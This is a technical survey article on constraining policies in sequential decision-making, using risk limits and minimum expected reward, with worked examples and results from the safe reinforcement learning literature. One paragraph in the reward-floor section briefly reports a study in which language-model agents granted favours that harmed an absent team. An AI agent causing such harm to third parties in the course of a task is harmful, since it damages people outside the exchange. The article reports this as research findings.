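# Minimum expected reward and maximum failure probability as constraints on policies in sequential decision-making

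## Policies, expected reward and the probability of failure

In sequential decision-making, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situations it meets later. Controlling a delivery robot or drone, treating a patient and operating a chemical plant can all be sequential decision problems. Two numbers describe much about a policy, or fixed way of acting: its average total reward and its probability of failure, meaning a crash, an explosion or another event that ends the run.

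Neither expected reward nor the probability of failure is enough to judge a policy by itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of methods by which agents learn from reward, gives the example of a drone that achieves a high throughput by flying too close to obstacles. Its average reward is excellent, but the risk of collision makes it unacceptable. A drone that never takes off avoids that risk but earns too little reward. Safety researchers usually set a limit on the probability of failure and maximise expected reward within it. One can also require a minimum expected reward, which rules out safe policies that fall below it and sometimes leaves no acceptable policy.

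The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given situation, while a randomised policy may draw among several, say the left road with probability 0.7 and the right road with 0.3. Definitions differ on how much of the past a policy may use. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, let it depend only on the current state, whereas Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies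 in Markov Decision Processes*, let it depend on the whole history of the run.

Write R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps. The expected reward of a policy π is

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may do, in the transitions and in the policy's own draws. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every step counts in full. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run can go on for ever, and runs that are certain to end can do without it. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, add up plain totals, since they study models in which no state can recur. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, do the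 same for runs of unlimited length, but there they have to assume that the totals stay finite.

The model represents failure with a set of failure states, such as those in which a robot no longer works. Brázdil and colleagues make each failure state a sink, where the agent remains and earns no more reward whatever it does. The risk of a policy π, written ρ(π), is the probability that a run under π ever enters a failure state.

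In finance, "risk" usually refers to the spread of returns or the chance of a low one. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argue for treating the probability of failure separately from both. In a chemical plant the reward is the yield, and it seems wrong to them to count an explosion as a large negative yield when lives are at stake. Doing so also hides the probability of an explosion, which an operator would want to limit. Variance is not a substitute for this probability, because they found that a policy that runs into the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that runs to the goal as fast as possible.

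Risk is a property of a whole policy and cannot generally be judged from a single action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call a policy safe when it reaches a bad state with probability at most some threshold, and they illustrate the point with a small model. The agent reaches one of two places with equal probability, and each place offers a harmless action and a fatal one. With a threshold of 0.5, a policy that takes the fatal action in only one place is safe, because it fails with probability 0.5, but a policy that takes it in both places always fails. Whether the fatal action is acceptable in one place therefore depends on what the policy would do in the other, even though each run visits only one of them.

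### Risk as an expected total

Although risk is a probability and reward a sum, both fit the same mould. Keep a second account beside the rewards, in which the agent pays a cost of 1 on entering a failure state and 0 at every other step. Failure ends the run, so the agent cannot pay twice. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The average of a quantity that takes only the values 0 and 1 equals the probability of the 1, and therefore

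ρ(π) = E[C₀ + C₁ + C₂ + …],

with Cₜ for the cost at step t and no discounting. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this with one technical refinement. They book the cost on the step out of the failure state, into an extra resting state, so that the formula also holds for a run that begins in failure.

If a run stops at its first failure, the expected number of failures equals the probability of failure. If the agent can instead enter an unsafe state, leave it and return, the expected total counts every visit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the expected number of visits is never smaller than the probability of at least one. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe zone in 1 run out of 100 and then spends five steps there has a probability of 0.01 and an expected count of 0.05. A limit on the expected count therefore guarantees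 the same limit on the probability, but it also rules out some policies that would have met the probability limit.

A discounted risk, by contrast, is never higher than the true one, because later failures weigh less. With γ = 0.95, a policy that fails with probability 0.10, always at step 20, has a discounted risk of about 0.036, so it would appear to meet a limit of 0.05. In one experiment, Geibel and Wysotzki used the discounted risk for learning, where it prevents oscillation, and checked the limit against the undiscounted risk.

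A constrained MDP is an MDP with several totals of this kind, where the task is to optimise the expected value of one while keeping the expected values of the others within limits. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Since risk is an expected total, maximising reward under a risk limit is a special case, as Brázdil and colleagues also observe. Results on constrained MDPs therefore apply, including the use of linear programming to solve models of moderate size, but applying them takes some care when the reward is discounted and the risk is not.

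A risk limit is also called a chance constraint, though that term is used loosely. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) applies it to any limit on the probability that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget. This is the same as the risk limit when the budget is 0 and only failure states have a cost. When the budget is positive and costs accumulate during the run, how much more cost the agent can incur within the budget depends on how much it has already incurred, so the paper lets the policy depend on more than the current state. Other constraints in the survey by Wachi and colleagues must hold at every step.

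### Three problems

Let δ be the risk limit, the largest acceptable risk, and r the reward floor, the smallest acceptable expected reward. One can then pose three problems:

- **(A)** maximise J(π) subject to ρ(π) ≤ δ
- **(B)** minimise ρ(π) subject to J(π) ≥ r
- **(C)** find any policy π with ρ(π) ≤ δ and J(π) ≥ r

A policy is feasible if it meets every constraint, and a problem is feasible if it has such a policy. In the finite models of Heck and colleagues, a minimum-risk policy always exists, so problem A is feasible exactly when that minimum risk is at most δ. Problem B is feasible when some policy has an expected reward of at least r. Problem C requires a single policy that meets both constraints, so it may be infeasible even when A and B are both feasible.

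Forejt and colleagues, who work on the automatic verification of systems with random behaviour, call A and B numerical queries and C an achievability query. In robotics, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) address a version of problem B in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. They minimise quantities such as control effort, instead of risk, while keeping the expected return above a set minimum.

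### A vehicle with four plans

In this example, a vehicle has to carry a load over rough ground. It can stay parked or take a long, medium or short route, and each of these choices is a complete policy. The numbers are invented. The rewards are averages over all runs, including those in which the vehicle ends up in a ditch.

| Plan | Risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 0.02 | 6 |
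| Middle | 0.045 | 7 |
| Short | 0.10 | 10 |

If we plot the plans with risk on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis, Stay is in the bottom left corner. Long is slightly to the right of Stay and more than halfway up the plot. Short is at the top, far to the right. Middle is between Long and Short, a little lower than one might expect.

With a strict limit of δ = 0.01, Stay is the only one of the four plans that qualifies, so it is the correct answer to problem A. The vehicle is then perfectly safe but delivers nothing. This reward of 0 is useless, but problem A allows it because it sets no minimum expected reward.

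The amount of reward lost to a strict risk limit varies from problem to problem. Brázdil and colleagues warn that low-risk policies may bring little expected reward, but the loss was moderate in the smallest of their maze tests, where a robot collects gold among traps that may destroy it. Their algorithm averaged a reward of 40 with a risk limit of 0, about 47 with a limit of 0.1 and about 52 with a limit of 0.25. In another maze, the robot could not step towards the gold without risking a trap, so under a limit of 0 it had to circle through four cells, at a fixed penalty per step, until a random slip carried it onward.

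Minimising risk without considering reward is worse. Among the four plans it selects Stay, and it would do so however good Long became, since no policy can have a lower risk than standing still in a harmless place. Roboticists call a similar failure the "freezing robot problem", in which a planner in a dense crowd rates every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) notes that milder forms, such as a car creeping across an intersection, occur at lower densities. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that keeps replanning without moving, because at each moment doing nothing scores slightly better than committing to a route. The parallel is loose, since such planners weigh several factors, of which the probability of failure is at most one, but inaction can score best in them as it can in risk minimisation.

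The policy with the least risk sometimes has nearly the same value as one that ignores risk. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, the agent cannot choose to stay put, and with probability 0.21 it slips in a wrong direction, perhaps into an error state. The minimum-risk policy heads for a goal, because reaching one ends the danger. Its mean value is 0.442, compared with 0.46 for the policy that ignores risk. Geibel and Wysotzki still hold that the minimum-risk policy is generally not the one people want, and that the user should specify how much risk is acceptable.

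### Mixing plans, and the frontier

The vehicle has more than four policies to choose from, because it can also pick between two plans at random before setting out. If it follows Short with probability p and Long otherwise, the risk is 0.02(1 − p) + 0.10p and the expected reward is 6(1 − p) + 10p, because both are averages over runs. As p goes from 0 to 1, the pair (risk, expected reward) traces the straight line from Long to Short. At p = 0.5, the pair is (0.06, 8).

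That line runs just above Middle. At p = 0.3125, the mixture has the same risk as Middle, 0.045, but an expected reward of 7.25 instead of 7. At p = 0.25, it has the same expected reward as Middle but a risk of 0.04. The middle route is therefore worth considering only for a vehicle that may not randomise.

Mixing all the plans fills a triangle with corners at Stay, Long and Short, and Middle lies inside. More generally, Forejt and colleagues state that, as long as rewards are finite, the achievable combinations of probabilities and expected totals form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. In one of their examples, two deterministic policies differ in how often they reach each of two target states, and randomising yields only the line between their points. On that line, a probability of 0.7 for one target leaves at most 0.3 for the other. Dima and colleagues prove for their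 models that every corner of the shape comes from a deterministic, memoryless policy. A coin toss at the start requires memory because the vehicle must store the result, but they use the known fact that for any policy with memory there is a memoryless one, possibly randomised at each step, with the same expected totals.

The frontier, also known as the Pareto curve, is the set of risk and reward pairs in which neither number can be improved without worsening the other. With randomisation, the vehicle's frontier rises steeply from Stay to Long, then less steeply to Short. Without randomisation, it consists of the four separate points Stay, Long, Middle and Short.

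This drawing shows the solutions to all three problems. For A, the solution is the highest point on or to the left of the vertical line at δ. With δ = 0.05, that point is a mixture of Long and Short with a reward of 7.5. For B, the solution is the leftmost point on or above the horizontal line at r. With r = 7, that point has a risk of 0.04. For C, any point that meets both constraints is a solution. With δ = 0.05 and r = 7, these points form a small region that includes Middle. With δ = 0.01 and r = 5, there is no solution, because the highest reward with a risk of at most 0.01 is 3, from an even mixture of Stay and Long.

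### Five views

The literature contains five main approaches to combining the two numbers. Geibel and Wysotzki, like Brázdil and colleagues, limit the risk and maximise the reward, which is problem A. Bohez and colleagues require a minimum reward and minimise a cost, which is problem B when the cost is risk. A third approach trades one against the other by maximising J(π) − Mρ(π), where the penalty coefficient M sets how much reward a unit of risk is worth. A fourth takes a policy already in use as a reference and requires a new policy to match it. For reward, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires that a learner never do significantly worse than the reference at any time, and *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires this in every episode. Finally, Dima and colleagues specify a range of acceptable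 expected totals, called an aspiration set, and give the agent nothing to maximise within it.

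## Limit the risk and maximise the reward

Problem A, which maximises reward under a risk limit, appeals most to people who build machines that can kill someone or destroy themselves. They can often say in advance what frequency of disasters is acceptable, but seldom how much reward would be enough, because they would always welcome a shorter trip or a higher yield.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, give the example of a passenger in a small personal aircraft who wants to fly from Provincetown, Massachusetts, to Bedford and spend five to ten minutes over a scenic area on the way. The aircraft must avoid a no-fly zone and a storm whose path is uncertain. The passenger accepts at most a 0.001% chance of entering either one, and wants to save time or fuel within that limit. A limit of zero would be useless because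 there is always some chance that a gust will push the aircraft off course. Setting no limit would be dangerous because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so a planner that optimises well would leave no margin for error. Users can also set separate limits for different failures. One version of the flight plan allows a 1% chance of failing to carry out the planned stages, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering an obstacle.

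Like Geibel and Wysotzki, Ono and colleagues reject using a large negative reward to discourage accidents, because it guarantees no particular bound on the probability of an accident. They make the same criticism of constrained MDPs, which limit expected costs. The criticism is right about costs in general but too broad, because if the only cost is 1, incurred once on failure, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure.

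Reservoir management was an early application of risk limits to sequential decisions. Brázdil and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by L. A. Rossman that combined a reliability constraint with dynamic programming (working out the best decisions backwards from the last period) and randomised rules for releasing water. Sniedovich and Nielsen (1983), in *Reliability constrained reservoir control problems*, also studied randomised strategies. Geibel and Wysotzki, whose work first appeared in 2005, brought risk limits into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience and needs no model in advance. They tested their approach on a feed tank with random inflows, where the agent had to hold the outflow near a target while keeping the tank's level and concentrations within set ranges with a prescribed probability. Ono and colleagues, apparently unaware of the reservoir papers, knew of no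 other MDP work with chance constraints.

Ono and colleagues' own planner handles continuous positions and speeds, which a finite table of states cannot represent. It divides the limit among the steps of the flight, which works because the probability of at least one failure is never larger than the sum of the probabilities at each step. With δ = 0.05 and ten steps, an even division gives each step 0.005. The planner can choose an uneven division instead, allowing most of the risk where passing close to an obstacle saves the most time. Its plans are somewhat more cautious than necessary because the sum overstates the true probability, and the method assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed noise.

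### The linear programme

With a finite model that is known and fairly small, one can solve problem A exactly. The obvious unknowns are the probabilities with which the policy picks each action, but they are awkward to work with, because the probability of a long run is a product of many of them. A change of variables removes the products. Call the sequence of states and actions so far a history. For each history h, let x(h) be the probability that the policy produces h, and let x(h, a) be the probability that it produces h and then takes action a. The conditions are:

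- x(start) = 1, because every run begins in the starting state.
- x(h) = Σₐ x(h, a) for every unfinished history, because the agent takes exactly one action there.
- x(h, a, t) = x(h, a) · P(t | h, a), where the left side is the probability of the longer history in which action a leads to state t, and P is the transition probability.
- Σ x(h) ≤ δ, where the sum runs over the complete histories that end in failure.

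No x may be negative. The objective is to maximise the sum of x(h) · G(h) over all complete histories h, where G(h) is the discounted reward collected along h.

The first three conditions are flow equations: one unit of probability enters at the start and is conserved as it divides at every action and chance event. Only the last condition involves risk. Each line is a sum of unknowns with fixed coefficients, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably. In the resulting policy, the agent takes action a in history h with probability x(h, a)/x(h).

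The vehicle with four plans makes a single decision, so its programme has four unknowns, the probabilities of choosing each plan. With δ = 0.05, the programme is to maximise 6x(Long) + 7x(Middle) + 10x(Short), subject to 0.02x(Long) + 0.045x(Middle) + 0.10x(Short) ≤ 0.05, with the four probabilities adding up to 1. If the vehicle may not randomise, Short is too risky and Middle is the best remaining plan, with a reward of 7. If it may randomise, the optimal policy chooses Long with probability 0.625 and Short with probability 0.375, which gives a risk of 0.0125 + 0.0375 = 0.05 and an expected reward of 3.75 + 3.75 = 7.5.

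No other mixture within the risk limit earns more. Each of the four plans has a reward of at most 5 plus 50 times its risk, with equality for Long and Short. The same bound therefore holds for every mixture, so one with a risk of at most 0.05 earns at most 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. The 50 is the Lagrange multiplier of the risk constraint, the rate at which the best reward changes with the limit δ. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.06 would add 0.5 to the best reward.

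The optimum here randomises between two plans, which is typical. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with one constraint and both totals discounted equally, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and there between only two actions. They still limited their own algorithm to deterministic policies, partly because such an agent behaves more predictably. For the vehicle, this restriction lowers the reward by 0.5. It can also make the computation harder, because finding the best deterministic policy is no longer a plain linear programme.

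### Models too large to write out

The number of histories grows quickly with their length. With four actions and three possible outcomes for each, there are about 62 billion histories of ten steps. Merging histories that end in the same state helps, but a model may have millions of states. Ayton and Williams (2018) also point out in *Vulcan* that the best action in one state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy, so a planner cannot choose the action for each state separately.

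One remedy is to explore only the promising part of the tree. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) guides the search with estimates of future reward and risk. The risk estimate never exceeds the true risk, so the algorithm can safely drop any branch whose estimated risk is too high. It finds optimal deterministic policies over a fixed number of steps, including for agents that observe their state only partially. The paper applies it to restoring power supplies and to autonomous science agents.

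But good estimates are hard to find in unfamiliar environments, and without them the search may have to go through every possible policy. *Vulcan* uses random simulation instead, which at worst explores every state but not every policy. Optimistic risk estimates are also dangerous if the search stops early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3. The search counts the risk of an unexamined branch as 0, so it accepts a policy with an estimated risk of 1/4 when the true risk is at least 3/4.

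Brázdil and colleagues keep the linear programme but apply it to a small sample of the tree. Their algorithm, RAlph, borrows from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. At each step of a run, RAlph simulates many possible futures, favouring actions that have led to high rewards or that it has rarely tried, and stores them in a search tree. Where a branch stops before the end of the run, a predictor estimates the remaining reward and risk. The predictor is a table that averages what followed each state in earlier runs. RAlph solves the linear programme over the search tree, draws its next action from the resulting probabilities, adjusts the risk limit for the rest of the run and repeats the process.

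A small example from their paper shows how predictions affect the agent's choice. In the starting state, action a earns 1 and leads with equal probability back to the start or to failure. Action b earns nothing and leads to a harmless resting state. The discount factor is 0.95 and the risk limit is 0.6. Suppose the predictor estimates a further reward of 1 and a further risk of 0.4 after a safe return to the start, and wrongly estimates a risk of 0.1 in the resting state. If the agent takes a with probability x, its estimated reward is 0.5x · 1.95 + 0.5x · 1 = 1.475x. Its estimated risk is 0.5x · 0.4 + 0.5x · 1 + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.6x, so x can be at most 0.833. With the correct risk of 0 for the resting state, the maximum would be 0.857. This error makes the agent slightly too cautious, but underestimating the risk would take it over the limit without warning.

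Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with RAMCP, an earlier algorithm that also solves a linear programme over a sampled tree but learns nothing from one run to the next. They tested both on four mazes with gold and traps, and on two random walks in which the agent gambles with its wealth and fails if it loses everything. Each algorithm had one hour for 1,000 test runs.

| Task | States | Risk limit | RAMCP: reward, risk | RAlph: reward, risk |
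|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 30.8, 0.082 | 46.8, 0.094 |
| Maze 2 | 44 | 0.1 | out of time | 65.8, 0.075 |
| Maze 3 | 1,136 | 0.1 | 93.2, 0.649 | 281.7, 0.001 |
| Maze 4 | 6,553,600 | 0.1 | out of time | 1,311.1, 0.062 |
| Random walk 1 | 50 | 0.05 | 17.8, 0.234 | 23.3, 0.035 |
| Random walk 2 | 200 | 0.05 | out of time | 97.3, 0.007 |

RAMCP's high risks come from too little computing time rather than from a different aim. With five times as many simulations per step, its risk in the third maze fell to 0.411 and its reward rose to 162. RAlph needed about 14 minutes of training for the largest maze. In the random walks, RAlph learned the sensible rule of playing the safer gamble while poor and the riskier one later.

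RAlph does not guarantee that its policy is the best one or that it meets the risk limit. Its measured risk stayed within the limit in every test, but 1,000 runs are too few to be certain that the true risk did too. In the first maze, the measured risk was 0.094 with a standard error of about 0.009, so the true risk could be slightly above 0.1. A policy with a true risk of 0.3% would still complete 1,000 runs without a failure about one time in twenty.

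The largest maze also shows that the search misses good policies. RAlph earned 1,276 with δ = 1, which permits every policy, but 1,311 with δ = 0.1. Loosening a limit cannot lower the true maximum, because every policy that met the strict limit still qualifies. Brázdil and colleagues explain that a strict limit confines the search to a much smaller part of the model, which helps whenever the risky paths are not the best ones. When guarantees matter more than handling large models, they recommend a 2012 method by Teichteil-Königsbuch that solves linear programmes over the whole model. Its largest reported test had 752 states.

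### Constrained reinforcement learning in 2026

Most current work trains a neural network by trial and error, without a model that a planner could search. The usual method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. Because the weight lags behind the policy, learners tend to swing between unsafe and overcautious behaviour. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a correction that acts only while the policy breaks the limit. The correction is weaker where small changes in the policy alter the cost a lot, which prevents overshooting, and stronger where they alter it little.

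They tested CSPO on nine simulated tasks against eleven other methods, with a limit of 25 on the average cost of a run. In PointGoal, a navigation task, CSPO earned a reward of 23.8 with a cost of 23.7. At least four other methods exceeded the limit on this task, with costs between 26.9 and 30.8. But in HalfCheetah, a running task, a 2020 method called FOCOPS earned 2,871 within the limit, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

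Several established methods therefore exceed the limit even on average, and meeting it on average is a weak requirement. These costs accumulate whenever the robot moves too fast or enters an unsafe region, so a policy can meet a limit of 25 and still do something unsafe in every run. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues criticise constrained MDP methods for this in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agent learns both how safe each action is and how much reward to expect from it. The safety value caps the action's combined value, so a large reward cannot make up for poor safety.

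In eleven simulated tasks with an adversary that disturbed the robot, the average cost of Rao and colleagues' method never exceeded 0.03. PPO-Lag, a common weighted-cost method, averaged 153 in one of these tasks, although the result varied enormously between training runs. The safer method sometimes earned less reward. In a walking task it earned 2,870 with a cost of zero, while PPO-Lag earned 3,963 with a cost of 0.25. Rao and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe at all times when it stores its values exactly, in a table, but they concede that this guarantee does not hold with neural networks. Their approach amounts to a risk limit of zero, so it suits tasks in which some policy can withstand every disturbance, unlike the flight to Bedford.

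### When no policy meets the limit

If the vehicle has already set out and can no longer choose Stay, no policy can meet a limit of 0.01, because even Long has a risk of 0.02. In such cases, Brázdil and colleagues seek the highest expected reward among the policies with the lowest possible risk, so the vehicle would take Long. RAlph finds this policy by solving a second linear programme that minimises risk, replacing δ with the result and solving the original programme again.

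This fallback makes sense when the agent has to act. If it could still stop and ask, reporting that no plan meets the limit might be more useful than choosing the least bad plan. RAlph also cannot distinguish a limit that is out of reach from risk predictions that are too pessimistic. During training it treats the predictions as too pessimistic and explores without regard to the linear programme, so it may exceed the limit while it learns.

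Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm first learns the minimum-risk policy, which shows whether the risk limit is attainable. It then gives reward more and more weight until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit. In their grid world, the limit was 0.13 from every starting cell. The policy that ignored risk exceeded it from two cells, and the algorithm stopped at a policy between that one and the minimum-risk policy.

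A related literature studies agents that have to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The standard model assumes that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) drops this assumption and allows dead ends, which are states from which no policy can reach the goal. One of its examples is an ascent of Mount Everest, where the dead end is the climber's death, which has infinite cost. Every policy has some probability of death and therefore an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. The paper instead ranks policies by their probability of reaching the summit, then compares the costs of those with the highest probability, counting only successful runs.

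The computation has two stages. The first finds P\*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s, and discards every action that does not attain it. The second minimises cost in a modified model that describes only successful runs, where the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a becomes P(s′ | s, a) · P\*(s′)/P\*(s). For example, if the best action in s leads with equal probability to a dead end or to a state from which the goal is certain, then P\*(s) = 0.5 and the modified probability of reaching the good state is 0.5 · 1/0.5 = 1. The modified model has no dead ends, so ordinary methods work again. Kolobov and colleagues also prove that a large enough finite penalty for dead ends selects the same policies. On 21 test problems, a penalty of 500 was enough and made the computation at least ten times faster.

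This strict ranking never trades safety for a lower cost. If one route reaches the goal with probability 0.981 at a cost of 1,000 and another with probability 0.980 at a cost of 10, the ranking selects the first. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) suggests that such policies may be too conservative, and minimises cost among all policies that fail with probability at most ε. If ε is the smallest attainable failure probability, this problem is equivalent to the risk-first ranking. If ε is larger, it is problem A with cost in place of reward, and the best policy again chooses at random among deterministic policies.

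To make the problem tractable, Otsubo replaces the failure probability with a discounted count of the steps at which the agent has not yet reached the goal, giving step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The weights add up to 1 for a run that never reaches the goal and to 1 − γ²⁰ for one that reaches it after 20 steps, which is 0.18 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.002 at γ = 0.9999. The count therefore overstates the probability of failure, whereas a discounted risk understates it. Any policy that keeps the count within the failure limit also meets the true limit, though a small γ would exclude many good policies.

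### Spending the whole allowance

The main objection to problem A is that risk does not affect the choice among policies that meet the limit. Suppose the vehicle can choose only between Long, with a risk of 0.02 and a reward of 6, and a shortcut with a risk of 0.05 and a reward of 6.01. With δ = 0.05, the solution to problem A is the shortcut, which increases the reward by 0.01 but leaves three more vehicles in every hundred in a ditch.

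The trade-off was less extreme in RAlph's largest maze. With a limit of 0, the robot earned 1,270 on average and survived all 1,000 test runs. With a limit of 0.1, it earned 1,311, about 3% more, but failed in 62 of the 1,000 runs. Whether the extra reward justifies the failures depends on the price of a robot, which the problem does not include.

A natural reply is that δ is already meant to be the most risk that is acceptable, so someone who finds 0.05 too much for the shortcut has set it too high and should lower it. The linear programme's multiplier helps with this, because it measures how much reward is gained per unit of risk at the limit. It was 50 in the original four-plan problem, but is only a third for Long and the shortcut.

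This reply is convincing when the limit is set externally, for instance by a licensing rule that applies whatever the trip is worth. It is weaker when the acceptable risk depends on the gain, because a designer then has to know the frontier before choosing δ, which undermines the claim that δ can be fixed in advance. Ayton and Williams handle such cases with risk-bounding functions, which let the limit rise with the expected reward.

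## Require a minimum reward and minimise the risk

People who send out a vehicle usually know what the trip has to achieve, such as delivering a load before dark or supplying a site with twenty tonnes a day. They may find it much harder to say whether a 2% or a 4% chance of ending in a ditch is tolerable. Problem B minimises risk subject to a reward floor, so they only have to specify the minimum reward. *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions*, a 2009 paper on investment, makes the same case in finance, where a fixed target or a competing benchmark is often easier to specify than a tolerance for risk. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for seeking a result that is good enough instead of the best one.

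Any floor above 0 also rules out staying parked, which every risk limit allows. Once a policy meets the floor, extra reward doesn't affect the choice, so the vehicle takes no added risk to earn it. If the only options are Long and the shortcut that earns 0.01 more, the vehicle takes Long under a floor of 6, whereas it took the riskier shortcut under a risk limit of 0.05.

Penalising harm without requiring a minimum reward does not protect useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built on language models could grant one another favours, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in these cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of all favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success of the agents who asked fell by the same amount. A minimum favour rate would have stopped the agents from reducing harm by granting fewer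 favours overall, though harm might then have fallen less.

### The four plans with a floor of 7

The linear programme for problem B is the one for problem A with the objective and the constraint exchanged. For the vehicle with four plans and a minimum expected reward of 7, it minimises 0.02x(Long) + 0.045x(Middle) + 0.10x(Short), subject to 6x(Long) + 7x(Middle) + 10x(Short) ≥ 7 and the four probabilities adding up to 1.

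If the vehicle may not randomise, only Middle and Short meet the minimum reward, and Middle is safer, with a risk of 0.045. If it may randomise, the best policy chooses Long with probability 0.75 and Short with probability 0.25. Its expected reward is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7, the same as Middle's, but its risk is lower, at 0.015 + 0.025 = 0.04.

No mixture that meets the floor has a lower risk. Rearranging the bound from problem A shows that the risk of any mixture is at least (reward − 5)/50, which is 0.04 at a reward of 7. The Lagrange multiplier of the floor is therefore 1/50, so each further unit of required reward adds 0.02 to the risk. When the floor is below 6, the best policies mix Stay and Long, and a further unit adds only about 0.003.

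Requiring a minimum reward does not reduce safety if the minimum is low enough that some harmless policy already meets it. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) has a similar result for decisions that rest on uncertain forecasts. The user sets an acceptable cost, and the method minimises "fragility", the rate at which the actual cost can exceed this target as the forecast gets worse. If some decision keeps even its worst-case cost within the target, the minimum fragility is zero.

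### Learning under a floor

Bohez and colleagues developed their method because robot controllers trained on reward alone tend to switch the motors rapidly between extremes. This can earn the maximum reward in simulation, but on a real machine it wastes energy and wears out the parts. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, α times the control effort, from the reward, and to keep trying values of α until the robot behaves as desired. Bohez and colleagues instead solve

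minimise E[Q_c] subject to E[Q_r] ≥ V,

where Q_r and Q_c are the expected discounted reward and cost from the current step onwards, and V is the floor. A floor of r̄ per step corresponds to V = r̄/(1 − γ), because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). With their γ of 0.99, a floor of 0.9 per step becomes a V of 90.

These experiments mostly minimise control effort or motor power. None of them measures the probability of failure, so they show how a learner performs under a reward floor but provide little evidence about how safe the resulting policy is.

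The learner maximises λ(Q_r − V) − Q_c and adjusts the multiplier λ during learning. λ rises while the reward is below the required minimum, giving reward more weight, and falls while the reward is above it, giving cost more weight. If the process settles, λ is the trade-off a designer would otherwise have to find by hand.

The vehicle example shows how this works and why it may not settle quickly. For a given λ, the best plan maximises λ times reward minus risk. At λ = 0.03, Short scores 0.20 and Long 0.16. At λ = 0.01, Long scores 0.04 and Short 0. They tie at λ = 0.02. Suppose the floor is 7 and λ starts high. The vehicle takes Short and exceeds the floor by 3, so λ falls until it drops below 0.02. The vehicle then takes Long and falls below the floor by 1, so λ rises, but a third as fast. In the long run, the vehicle takes Long three times for each time it takes Short, which is the optimal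 mixture. In any single round, however, it either falls below the floor or runs a risk of 0.10.

Bohez and colleagues saw such swings in a simulated four-legged robot, which alternated between walking too slowly at a low cost and too fast at a high cost before training converged. Its speed became much steadier when they required a minimum reward in each state and used separate multipliers for different states.

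During training, a robot usually meets the floor first and lowers the cost afterwards. An untrained robot misses the floor because it cannot do the task yet, and λ stays high until it can. Bohez and colleagues start λ at its maximum. They also divide the expression by λ + 1, so that the weights on reward and cost add up to 1 and a large λ does not destabilise learning. In one test, a real robot arm had to reach for a point while keeping a cube visible to a camera 95% of the time. For about 200 training steps, only visibility improved. Then the arm began to learn to reach, and the weights shifted to about 80% for reaching and 20% for visibility.

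This order matters for safety. Some algorithms for constrained MDPs start from a policy that meets the constraints and only move to others that do. Staying parked may be enough to meet a risk limit, but an agent often can't meet a reward floor until it has learned the task, so these algorithms can't be used at the start. If the cost were risk, the agent would also give it the least weight early in training, when it is least competent, so a simulator would be the obvious place for that phase.

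### What the floor saved

Bohez and colleagues compared three ways of training simulated robots: with a required minimum reward of 0.9 per step, on reward alone, and on the benchmark's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for gentle control. Each entry gives the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, followed by the control cost.

| Task | Floor of 0.9 | Reward alone | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
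| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 0.891, 0.30 | 0.885, 1.92 | 0.895, 0.73 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.961, 5.6 | 0.964, 37.2 | 0.952, 27.5 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.869, 21.6 | 0.953, 26.8 | 0.957, 29.6 |

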